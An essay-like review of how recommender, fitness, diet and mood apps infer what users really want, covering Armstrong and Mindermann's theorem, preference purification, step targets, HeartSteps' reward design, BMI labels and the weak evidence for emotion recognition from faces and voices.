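Behaviour alone can't show a company which part of the user to side with, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as two components. A reward function gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. A "planner" turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both components from it.

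Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person values.

Suppose a woman scrolls through videos until 2 a.m. most nights and is tired at work. Here are four explanations.

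| What she values | How she acts on it | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Videos more than sleep | Effectively | More good videos |
| Sleep more than videos | Weakly, because the next video usually wins | A feed that stops at midnight |
| Sleep, and she hates videos | Perversely, by doing what she values least | Keeping videos away from her |
| Nothing | Automatically | Nothing in particular |

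All four fit what she does. Only the first two are believable, but they recommend opposite designs.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't show whether a user is weak-willed or rational. If she complains about her phone at breakfast, she may be weak-willed and mean it, or she may be rational and just enjoy complaining. If she installs an app blocker at noon and switches it off at midnight, that looks like a lapse, but someone could also say that her preference changed and she did what she wanted both times.

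When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. "She values doing exactly what she does, and does it" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is close to the shortest possible. "She values nothing and behaves this way automatically" is equally short. The weak-willed explanation is longer because it must also specify how weak her will is, at what times and for which videos.

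Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a sensible explanation of a user's behaviour from its opposite. Any account of what she values and how she pursues it has a counterpart in which all her values are reversed and she pursues the reverse of whatever she values. The two reversals cancel out, so the counterpart predicts the same behaviour, and the program that describes it is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the trivial explanations are among the simplest and that the reversed ones are about as simple as the originals, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. One reason they give is that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.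 Another is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even within one person.

To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann also call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that can't come from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Everyone makes such assumptions constantly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of assuming that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is unpleasant. The theorem doesn't make all explanations equally good, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will let software learn the rest from data. But an app that treats the woman's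 late nights as weakness still relies on a judgement somebody made.

Gorman and Armstrong also simulate a video recommender, perhaps unintentionally illustrating the problem. Every day the software picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five features of each video, such as its genre and storyline, relate to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, relate to the user's "irrationalities". The more closely a video matches the user on both sets, the more likely the user is to watch to the end. Only a match with the preferences benefits the user, and the benefit is measured on a scale where doing something else scores zero.

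| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about the user and maximises complete views | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Knows everything about the user and picks the video they would prefer | about 46% | about +3 |

A third version started with information about only the users' preferences. It served them better at first, then got worse as it learned which tricks worked on them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous for software to have than information about their preferences.

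The conclusion is plausible, but the simulation produces it only because its designers had already decided which features reflected preferences and which reflected irrationalities. Both sets of features play exactly the same role in the formula for whether someone finishes a video. Many people enjoy cliff-hangers, and if the designers had called a taste for them a preference and a taste for certain storylines an irrationality, the simulated users would have behaved in the same way but the calculated benefits would have been different.

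### Looking for the rational person inside

Economists faced the problem of separating impulses from considered preferences before platforms did. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today seems a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week. But this doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

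Many behavioural economists try to "purify" preferences. They ask what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and use the answer as the measure of that person's welfare. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes each person has an *inner rational agent*, a perfect reasoner whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Sound reasoning needs a psychological explanation as much as error does, and they know of none that would give everyone a complete and consistent set of preferences. Economists also cannot simply assume that slow, deliberate thinking would produce such preferences. It evolved later than fast thinking, and its main role may be to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty.

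The best argument in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also flawless reasoning, total recall and complete self-control. He knows everything about the pleasures of cake and the health benefits of fruit. These facts may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit. Similarly, a user who watches whichever of two videos is at the top of the screen may have no deeper preference that better software could find.

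Infante and colleagues allow that some cases are clearer. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, and it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two conflicting parts. If the woman who scrolls until 2 a.m. keeps trying to stop, she resembles the drug user, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model may describe her well. If she watches whatever comes next and has no settled view about it, she is more like Joe.

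*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the psychological objection, since consistency can be a standard for people without being a mechanism inside them. But consistency doesn't determine which attitude should change. The woman could make hers consistent by going to bed earlier, or by no longer minding that she is tired.

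Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist may simplify someone's messy choices to fit a model, as long as nobody presents the result as the person's true preferences or as the correction of an error. A platform could similarly give late-night viewing less weight and defend that as a policy, without claiming to know what users really want.

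### Errors that may not be errors

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) disputes behavioral economists' claim that people are systematically irrational. He argues that these economists have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no error at all.

One of Gigerenzer's examples concerns coin flips. Most people think that a run of heads, heads, tails is more likely to turn up than three heads in a row. Psychologists have called this a fallacy, because any three given flips are equally likely to produce either run. But suppose someone flips a coin four times. Of the 16 possible sequences, four contain heads, heads, tails, and only three contain three heads in a row, because one of those three, the sequence of four heads, contains the run twice. The popular answer is wrong for exactly three flips but right for longer sequences,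 which is where people usually come across such runs. Gigerenzer calls a judgement *ecologically rational* when it is sound in the conditions in which people make it.

Gigerenzer also argues that researchers have found little evidence that supposed biases do much damage. He cites a review of more than 100 studies of people with inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could repeatedly exploit such people, but none of the studies showed this happening. The review also found little evidence linking such inconsistencies to worse health, lower income or less happiness. Gigerenzer accepts that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove that there is none.

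A designer who treats watching videos at 2 a.m. as poor self-control could be applying the wrong standard. A nurse whose late shift ends at midnight may be relaxing before bed at that hour, as an office worker does at nine in the evening. The software records the time of viewing, and the designer judges it a problem because of their own idea of a normal bedtime.

Gigerenzer's case is less reassuring about feeds than it may seem, because the examples above concern judgements of probability and consistency of choice, not self-control. An ecologically rational habit also suits a particular environment, and platforms keep changing the environment, often judging the changes by whether people stay. Looking at whatever is new may work well among friends but badly in a feed that never runs out. Gigerenzer complains that people attribute nicotine addiction and obesity to consumers' short-sightedness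 and overlook the tobacco and food industries. On that view, the woman on her phone at 2 a.m. may have ordinary judgement, and the feed may need to change.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's concept of second-order desires offers a way to favour the desires a person endorses without assuming that the person's slower side is wiser. A man who schedules every hour of his week might wish he could lose an evening to silly videos. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, his patient side would presumably count the evening as a waste, but his second-order desire favours it. In Frankfurt's central case, the second-order desire opposes the impulse. An unwilling addict takes a drug while wanting not to want it, and so becomes, in a phrase Brown quotes, "a passive bystander to the forces that move him".

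Brown argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught their eye even though they would rather see videos like the first, or consider both kinds a waste of time. They may have hated it and kept watching anyway, or left it playing while their spouse talked to them. Software that uses only watch time records twelve seconds in every case and recommends similar videos.

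This argument is convincing about the information the software lacks, but it doesn't quite establish that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires, since software can satisfy a desire by accident. The Twitter experiment described in the previous section can't settle this, because its participants reported what they wanted to see rather than what they wanted to want.

Brown also cites stronger evidence, from an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and were still using them in the final weeks, with no reward for doing so. Locking one's own phone reveals much more about one's second-order desires than pausing for twelve seconds does. Strictly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because setting a limit is behaviour too. An observer needs a normative assumption to read the limit as the considered preference and the urge to break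 it as the impulse. Most people would share that assumption, including most of those who set the limits.

### What "on reflection" leaves open

Brown's main remedy is to ask people what they want, but steering a feed takes effort that many users don't make. When designers can't ask, they often try to work out what people would endorse on reflection. Anthropic, for example, applies this test to whether users should rely on its Claude assistants. Advocates of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, similarly say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This sounds neutral because the values come from the user and the designer only removes haste and confusion.

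But reflection can go in more than one direction, as the statistician Leonard Savage found when he faced two imaginary choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Together these preferences violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which he had helped to establish. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that in both choices only the first 11 tickets made a difference. He then reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

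Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the only correct answer. He could have reversed his first preference, or decided that the theory was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem. When the researchers argued for one side, some participants changed their minds, so what they endorsed on reflection depended partly on who was helping them reflect.

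Anyone who uses the test therefore has to decide when people should reflect, what they should know and who should ask them. The woman who scrolls at night may condemn her scrolling at breakfast, when she is tired, and defend it on a Saturday, when she remembers that the videos made her laugh. If her answers differ and a designer chooses the breakfast answer because it is more responsible, the designer is making the judgement that her reflection was supposed to replace. The question can also influence her answer. Infante and colleagues note that people give more weight to whatever part of life they are thinking about, so a survey about screen time may make screen time seem more important than it is.

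The test is still worth using because it can give the user some say in the judgement, provided the company actually asks her and acts on the answer. The woman can then see the question, object to its wording and later change her mind. She has no such say if the company predicts what she would endorse without ever checking.

Asking also has a drawback, because people don't always know in advance what they would endorse. Brown notes that some desires form only when something prompts them, and describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If those services had followed only the preferences she could have stated beforehand, she probably would never have seen those recommendations.

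## Healthy behaviour in fitness, food and sleep apps

Designers of health apps have to decide which of a user's wishes count, even though almost everyone wants to be healthy and medicine can supply a standard. People who agree that health is good can disagree about what it is, and an app needs a target much more specific than a definition, such as a number of steps, grams of salt or hours of sleep.

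### Normal function and vital goals

*Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021) compares two philosophers' definitions of health. Christopher Boorse defines health as the absence of disease, and disease as the failure of some part of the body to work as is normal for the species. Legs normally allow people to walk and run, so a broken leg is unhealthy. Boorse considers this a biological description that leaves open whether the condition is bad for the person who has it.

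Lennart Nordenfelt counts people as healthy if, in standard circumstances, they can achieve their "vital goals", the goals they need to achieve to be at least minimally happy. Sax imagines two young adults who are physically the same except that one has a knee injury that causes trouble when running. Boorse would call the injured person less healthy, but Nordenfelt could call the two equally healthy if the injured person has always hated running.

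The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem objected to deriving norms of health from averages. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La santé en librairie* illustrates his objection with a yogi who can hold his breath for a very long time and an athlete who breaks the high-jump record. Both are far from average but not abnormal, because they create new norms. For Canguilhem, being ill means having fewer possibilities. For example, a nursemaid who has to follow her employers to the Andes may discover only there that her breathing is inadequate. One drawback of his view, according to the article, is that a small tumour doesn't count as an illness as long as it doesn't restrict the person's life.

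An app that sets everyone the same step target is closer to Boorse than to Nordenfelt, since it applies one standard to every body. But walking 7,000 steps isn't the biological function of any organ. The target rests on a prediction that people who walk this much will stay well for longer, and on a judgement that the benefit is worth the effort. That judgement doesn't follow from Boorse's definition. An app would be closer to Nordenfelt if it asked what a user wanted to be able to do, such as climb the stairs to her daughter's flat, and based the target on her answer.

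Sax thinks neither definition is simply correct and that the right one depends on its purpose. A surgeon examining an injured knee has good reason to use Boorse's definition. A company that sells activity trackers has a commercial reason to define health as broadly as possible. In 2020, Fitbit told visitors to its website that fitness "is not just about gym time. It's all the time." MyFitnessPal's app store listing presented it as a calorie counter, but blog posts on subjects such as yoga, sleep and lunchtime strolls took up about 90% of its home screen. If everything people do affects their health, there is always something else to track, and they can never be sure they have done enough.

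### Ten thousand steps

The best-known target in fitness apps, 10,000 steps a day, comes from the name of a pedometer that the Japanese company Yamasa produced around 1965, the *manpo-kei*, or "10,000 steps meter". *Step Counting* (Bassett, Toth and colleagues, 2016) reports that people believed this much walking was enough to reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. According to *The Challenge of Measuring Exercise*, the American Heart Association later based its own recommendation on the Japanese campaign.

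Researchers also defended the number by citing how many steps people already take. *How many steps/day are enough?*, a 2011 review, reports that healthy adults typically take between 4,000 and 18,000 steps a day and calls 10,000 "reasonable" for them. Canguilhem's objection applies here because the range alone would equally support 6,000 or 15,000.

Much better evidence is now available from *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (Ding et al., 2025), which reviewed 57 studies that measured people's steps with a device and then followed their health. The table compares people who took 7,000 steps a day with people who took 2,000.

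| Outcome | Reduction in risk at 7,000 steps | Studies | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 47% | 14 | Moderate |
| Dementia | 38% | 2 | Moderate |
| Falls | 28% | 4 | Very low |
| Cardiovascular disease | 25% | 6 | Moderate |
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 3 | Moderate |
| Type 2 diabetes | 14% | 4 | Moderate |
| New cases of cancer | 6% (not statistically significant) | 2 | Low |

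For several outcomes, including death and cardiovascular disease, additional steps make less difference beyond around 5,000 to 7,000 a day. For others, including diabetes and depressive symptoms, the risk keeps falling at the same rate as steps increase. The data therefore don't establish a single step count that is enough. Ding and colleagues suggest that 7,000 may be a more realistic target for some people, while 10,000 remains suitable for those who are more active. Japan's health ministry chose 8,000 in its 2023 guide, according to *Every 1,000 steps matter*.

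The choice of step target also depends on which benefit matters most. *How many steps/day are enough? For older adults and special populations* summarises studies that compared people at a single point in time. Better health-related quality of life was associated with about 4,500 to 5,500 steps a day, and a healthier weight with 8,000 to 11,000. Going by these figures, an app maker who prioritised quality of life would set a much lower target than one who prioritised weight.

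None of these studies proves that walking caused the benefit. People who are already ill tend to walk less. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some probably remain. They also didn't analyse the results separately by age. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis of daily step count*, Daniel Bailey of Brunel University pointed out that the studies covered generally healthy people, so the findings don't easily apply to someone with a chronic condition.

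In the same collection of comments, the physiologist Steven Harridge suggested that, because humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, one could treat 7,000 or 10,000 steps as the default and ask what harm comes from doing less. Someone who took today's average as normal would describe the same data as showing the benefits of extra exercise.

### Wrong for everyone or wrong for someone

A norm can be mistaken in general, or it can be sound on average but wrong for a particular person. Better population studies corrected the general mistake that people need 10,000 steps a day to benefit. Most inactive people would very probably be healthier if they walked more, but advice to walk more may still be bad for a man with arthritic hips who has to spend two days in bed after a 7,000-step walk. Lowering the daily target from 10,000 to 7,000 steps corrects the general error, but he will still miss the target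 every day.

He might do better by swimming, but step counts represent swimming, cycling and rowing poorly. Missing the target could also put him off exercise. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) refers to growing evidence that fixed goals can discourage people, whose activity then stays the same or falls.

For many others, counting steps works well. Bassett and colleagues report that programmes using step counters can help inactive people add about 2,500 steps a day. For someone who starts at 2,000, that is half the increase needed to reach 7,000.

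### What HeartSteps rewards

Some apps learn when to encourage people to be active. HeartSteps, a research app developed at the universities of Michigan and Harvard, is a well-documented example. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes its second version, designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure.

Five times a day, the software decides whether to send a suggestion such as a short walk. It first checks whether the person is available, and sends nothing to someone who seems to be driving. It then estimates how much a suggestion would increase the reward, using information such as the person's location, the temperature and how much they have walked recently. It compares this gain with the estimated long-term downside of bothering them. The more likely the gain is to exceed the downside, the more likely the software is to send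 the suggestion. It updates its estimates every night.

The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. Using a logarithm affects whose steps matter most, because extra steps add more to the reward when the person would otherwise have hardly moved. Going from 50 steps to 100 adds 0.69, about 14 times as much as the 0.05 added by going from 1,000 to 1,050.

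To estimate the downside of bothering people, the software keeps a running "dosage". At each decision time, it multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the previous decision time. If the suggestions stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. The team included dosage because participants in the first version who had recently received many suggestions responded less to new ones and walked less later. Annoyance therefore counts only if it reduces future steps, so a suggestion that irritates someone who goes for a walk anyway still counts as a success.

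The reward gives no value to anything else that happens in those 30 minutes. Suppose a woman with chronic back pain lies down after lunch so that she can cook dinner for her children. On Nordenfelt's definition, the rest supports her health because it helps her do something that matters to her. HeartSteps gives it no more reward than half an hour of watching television. If she ignores the suggestions, the software may learn to send fewer of them at that time of day. The greater danger is that she follows one, because the software will then record a success even if she is in too much pain to cook that evening.

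Step counts also miss most care work. A man who spends the half hour bathing his elderly father may take very few steps. The second version of HeartSteps used a wrist-worn Fitbit, which added measurement errors. Bassett and colleagues note that wrist trackers miss steps when someone is pushing a stroller and record false steps when someone is folding laundry.

The HeartSteps team has since changed the reward. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that long-term activity seems to depend more on how people feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, designed for the ADAPT trial, which was due to begin in autumn 2026. The plan is for 75 people to use it for 36 weeks. The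 software will decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion, and its reward will be a weekly score for how participants feel about being active.

This makes learning harder, because the software has to work out which of 12 decisions affected one score. To help, the researchers drew a diagram of the causes they consider likely. In the diagram, a suggestion can make activity more enjoyable, but too many suggestions can make the app seem less useful, which may reduce enjoyment in later weeks. The researchers compared possible designs in a simulation based on data from an earlier trial.

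The woman with back pain should do better under this reward, since resting carries no direct penalty and a painful walk may lower her score. But the new reward still depends on judgements about what is good for her. Enjoyment matters in this design mainly because it keeps people active, and dull physiotherapy exercises might help her more than a walk she enjoys. Liu and colleagues also assume that people skip the weekly survey because they find the system a burden. A participant may also skip it because her child is in hospital, and the software will then lower its estimate of how useful she finds the app.

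Steps remain a common measure of success elsewhere. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-arm randomised trial of Google's PEARL system, which learns how to personalise activity messages in the Fitbit app. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), describes a plan to measure the system's effect on users' step counts.

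### Recipes and nutrition scores

A recipe recommender that only predicts what people will cook has the same weakness as a feed that only predicts clicks. One remedy is to re-rank recipes by an official nutrition standard. *The ethics of dietary apps* (Ryan, 2022) reproduces the World Health Organization's recommendations, which include getting no more than 30% of energy from fat, less than 10% from saturated fat and less than 10% from free sugars, and eating less than 5 grams of salt a day.

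In an invented example, the software gives each recipe one point for each of these four limits it meets, with the salt limit for a meal set at a third of the daily limit. It then multiplies the probability that the user will cook the recipe by the share of points earned.

| Recipe | Probability of cooking | Limits met | Score after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackerel and walnut salad | 0.8 | 3 of 4 | 0.6 |
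| Vegetable pasta | 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 0.7 |

The salad contains 600 calories and 40 grams of fat. A gram of fat provides about 9 calories, so 60% of the salad's energy comes from fat. This exceeds the WHO's limit, so the salad drops to second place. The limit is sound, but it is meant for a whole diet, and the software applies it to a single dish. If the user eats another 1,400 calories that day with only 20 grams of fat, fat will provide 27% of the day's energy, which is within the limit.

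The order also depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, as with the penalty on sad videos. Here a missed limit lowers the score by a quarter. If it lowered the score by a tenth, the salad would score 0.72 and stay ahead.

Even a correct score for a whole day's food can be wrong for the person eating it. Someone recovering from anorexia, for example, may need the richer meal. Ryan notes that allergies, religious rules, culture and access to food make general recommendations much more complicated to apply. He therefore turns to the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Sen contrasts someone fasting with someone starving. Both might log 600 calories in a dietary app, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat more.

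### Turning measurements into verdicts

Apps make value judgements in how they present a number, as well as in which target they choose. Sobey and Carter (2024), in *The Harmful Fetishisation of Reductive Personal Tracking Metrics in Digital Systems*, argue that many tracking systems use a single simplified measure for something as complex as health, and then turn the user's data into success or failure. Users can often change the target, but the system is still built on the assumption that they should have one. Fitbit's trackers, for example, show fireworks when someone reaches the daily step goal. A woman who stops short of her goal at 6,900 steps because her hip hurts doesn't get them, even though stopping may have been sensible.

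The main example is body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet introduced it in the 1830s to describe populations, and treated the average man as the ideal. Britain's National Health Service labels a BMI from 18.5 to 24.9 "healthy" for white people and one from 25 to 29.9 "overweight". A white man who is 1.75 metres tall therefore moves from "healthy" to "overweight" when his weight rises from 76 to 77 kilograms. The word "overweight" makes this sound like a fault, unlike a purely descriptive term such as "above average weight".

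Sobey and Carter also warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from differences across a population. People with different BMIs may have different risks, but this doesn't show that a person who changes their BMI will change their risk. The same caution applies to most of the evidence on steps. But Sobey and Carter go too far in saying there is no evidence that individuals become healthier by changing their BMI. In randomised trials, weight-loss programmes have reduced new cases of type 2 diabetes, although the participants also changed their diet and exercise.

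An app's judgement can do most harm to people who are already anxious about what it measures. Sobey and Carter cite research by Eikey and by Gorsuch on the harm that fitness and calorie tracking can do to people with eating disorders. They also cite what they consider a conservative estimate, that about one person in ten will have an eating disorder at some time. Sax reports that MyFitnessPal has more than 150 million users. If those users resembled the general population, about 15 million of them would have an eating disorder during their lives.

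That figure doesn't establish cause. Someone who already restricts their food has a reason to install a calorie counter, so eating disorders could be more common among users even if the app caused none. The app could also make an existing disorder worse, for instance by congratulating a dangerously thin person for staying under a limit. Randomly assigning people to use a calorie counter would help separate these possibilities. But an ethical trial would probably exclude those at highest risk, so a reassuring result wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

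Sleep scores raise a similar problem, and people can't simply decide to sleep better. Clinicians call the anxious pursuit of perfect sleep data "orthosomnia". A man who wakes feeling rested and then sees a poor score may worry, and the worry may keep him awake the next night. Again, a survey showing that people with sleep trackers worry more wouldn't prove that the trackers cause the worry, because bad sleepers have more reason to buy one. A better test is to show people randomly chosen scores and compare how they feel during the day.

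### The case for population targets

Evidence that apps help people needs the same scrutiny. Ryan cites a survey of 217 users of diet and nutrition apps, in which 57.6% strongly agreed that they ate healthy foods more often as a result. But the survey relied on users' own reports and probably missed many people who had tried an app and given up.

*NudgeRank* (2024) measured behaviour instead. Over 12 weeks, one group that received personalised health messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, compared with 2,909 for similar participants who received none. The difference of 179 steps is about two minutes' walking, which is small for each person but could matter across a large population, and messages are cheap to send. People who opened more messages also walked more, but this is weaker evidence, since keen walkers may have been more interested in the messages. People rated 11.7% of the messages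 they opened as useful and 1.9% as not useful, and left the rest unrated.

The best argument for population targets is that people can't always feel what is happening to their health. Many people with high blood pressure have no symptoms and can do everything they want. An app that asked only about their present goals would miss their higher risk of stroke, which large studies can detect. Nordenfelt could reply that a stroke would stop them from reaching those goals, but people would still need the population evidence to know about the danger.

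This argument supports telling people about their risks and suggesting a target as a starting point. It gives much less support for treating every missed target as a failure. The man with arthritic hips has good reason to know that walking more usually helps people live longer, but he also knows what 7,000 steps do to his hips, which the studies don't cover.

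## How emotions are labelled and which ones are treated as problems

An app that responds to mood has nothing like a fitness app's fairly accurate step count to start from, so its designers have to decide how the software will work out what a user feels. They also have to decide which feelings it should try to change. Even if the software identified grief correctly every time, the designers could still be wrong to treat grief as a problem.

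### From a signal to a label

Emotion recognition starts with something a device can record, such as a face, a voice, a message, a list of songs or a heart rate. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods for interpreting these recordings have changed. In older systems, engineers chose the features to extract from each signal and combined them to predict a category. Neural networks later learned the features from examples. The newest systems give a large language model the video, sound or text along with a question, and the model answers with a label, a score or an explanation.

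Someone has to choose which emotion labels a system can assign. Many systems use the six categories associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others use James Russell's model, which places every state on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (deactivated to activated). Excitement and relaxation, for example, are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so they can end up in almost the same place. Some researchers separate such states by adding a third scale for how much in control a person feels.

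The software also needs labelled examples. The label may be the person's own report, an observer's opinion or, in some studies of body signals, the emotion that a film clip was expected to produce. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (Site and Lipping, 2026) reviews several such datasets, which have about 30 participants on average, mostly aged 20 to 40. One of them, WESAD, recorded 15 graduate students in three states: neutral, stress and amusement. Researchers using it have reported 95% to 99% accuracy at detecting stress, but a model trained on only those three labels would have to assign one of them to a grieving person.

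A listening history is even less direct evidence of emotion. Spotify has given software developers a "valence" score for how cheerful each track sounds, and a designer could average these scores over an evening to estimate the listener's mood. Wu and colleagues distinguish the emotion that music expresses from the emotion it evokes, and neither is necessarily what the listener felt before pressing play. For example, a contented father may play an hour of sad songs because they send his baby to sleep.

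### What a face shows

The largest body of evidence concerns faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the common view that each of Ekman's six emotions has a characteristic expression, such as a scowl for anger. They report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.45 across emotions. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes (range 11% to 35%). This is better than chance for most of the emotions, but someone who looks for the expected face will usually miss the emotion.

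Software also has to avoid detecting anger in people who aren't angry, and most studies don't report how often people make these faces when they feel something else. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, but also at other times, such as when they are concentrating. Suppose a man is angry in 5% of the moments a camera records, and scowls in 25% of those moments and in 5% of the others. Angry scowls then make up 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% of all moments, and other scowls 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. Only about one in five of his scowls is an angry one, even though he is five times as likely to scowl when angry.

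Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, or pattern of measures, that reliably identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that may have no distinctive facial expression.

Some researchers are less sceptical. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 evocative videos. Averaged over many viewers, facial movements very accurately predicted the emotions people reported for each video, but individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could use the average to find out which scenes frighten audiences, but a personalisation system has to make a judgement about one viewer.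 Barrett and colleagues think such judgements might become possible if researchers studied individuals in depth, combining many measurements with information about the situation.

### Agreeing with observers

Models have improved considerably since that review, at least at agreeing with people who look at faces. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that process both images and text on 2,500 portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions. Agreement between two experts averaged 0.47 for the five emotions they agreed on most, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.55, so the models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other.

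Across all 40 emotions, however, agreement among the experts was only 0.20. For one portrait, they rated relief at 7, 3, 0 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 7. Scores also depended on the prompt. Hallmen and colleagues show that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0 on the five emotions when the prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, and 0.43 with a different prompt. An image generator made the portraits, so there were no real feelings to detect, and the test can measure only how a face looks to others, as Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge.

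Context also helps a model match observers. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) used 36 videos of people building a bird feeder with a robot's help. An older system often gave concentrating people a negative label where observers saw someone focused or content. Gemini's written descriptions were closer in meaning to the observers' descriptions, mainly because Gemini identified the objects in the scene. But when Gemini had to choose a single emotion from a list, its choices were not significantly closer than the older system's. The older system's descriptions were more negative than the observers', while Gemini's were more positive by a wider margin, so Gemini may have replaced one bias with another.

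If the aim is to respond to what someone feels, a better test is whether a model's rating matches that person's own. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' ratings of podcasts. The test recordings were of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings. On the paper's agreement measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

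| What the model estimated | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from the sound of the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

A model whose arousal estimates matched observers' ratings moderately well therefore gave almost no information about how activated speakers felt. Agreement on valence was much higher when people talked about something very significant to them, reaching 0.8 for a language model when the same model had rated the significance of the material. For the least significant material, agreement was close to zero. Choosing music to play while washing up is probably closer to this low-significance case.

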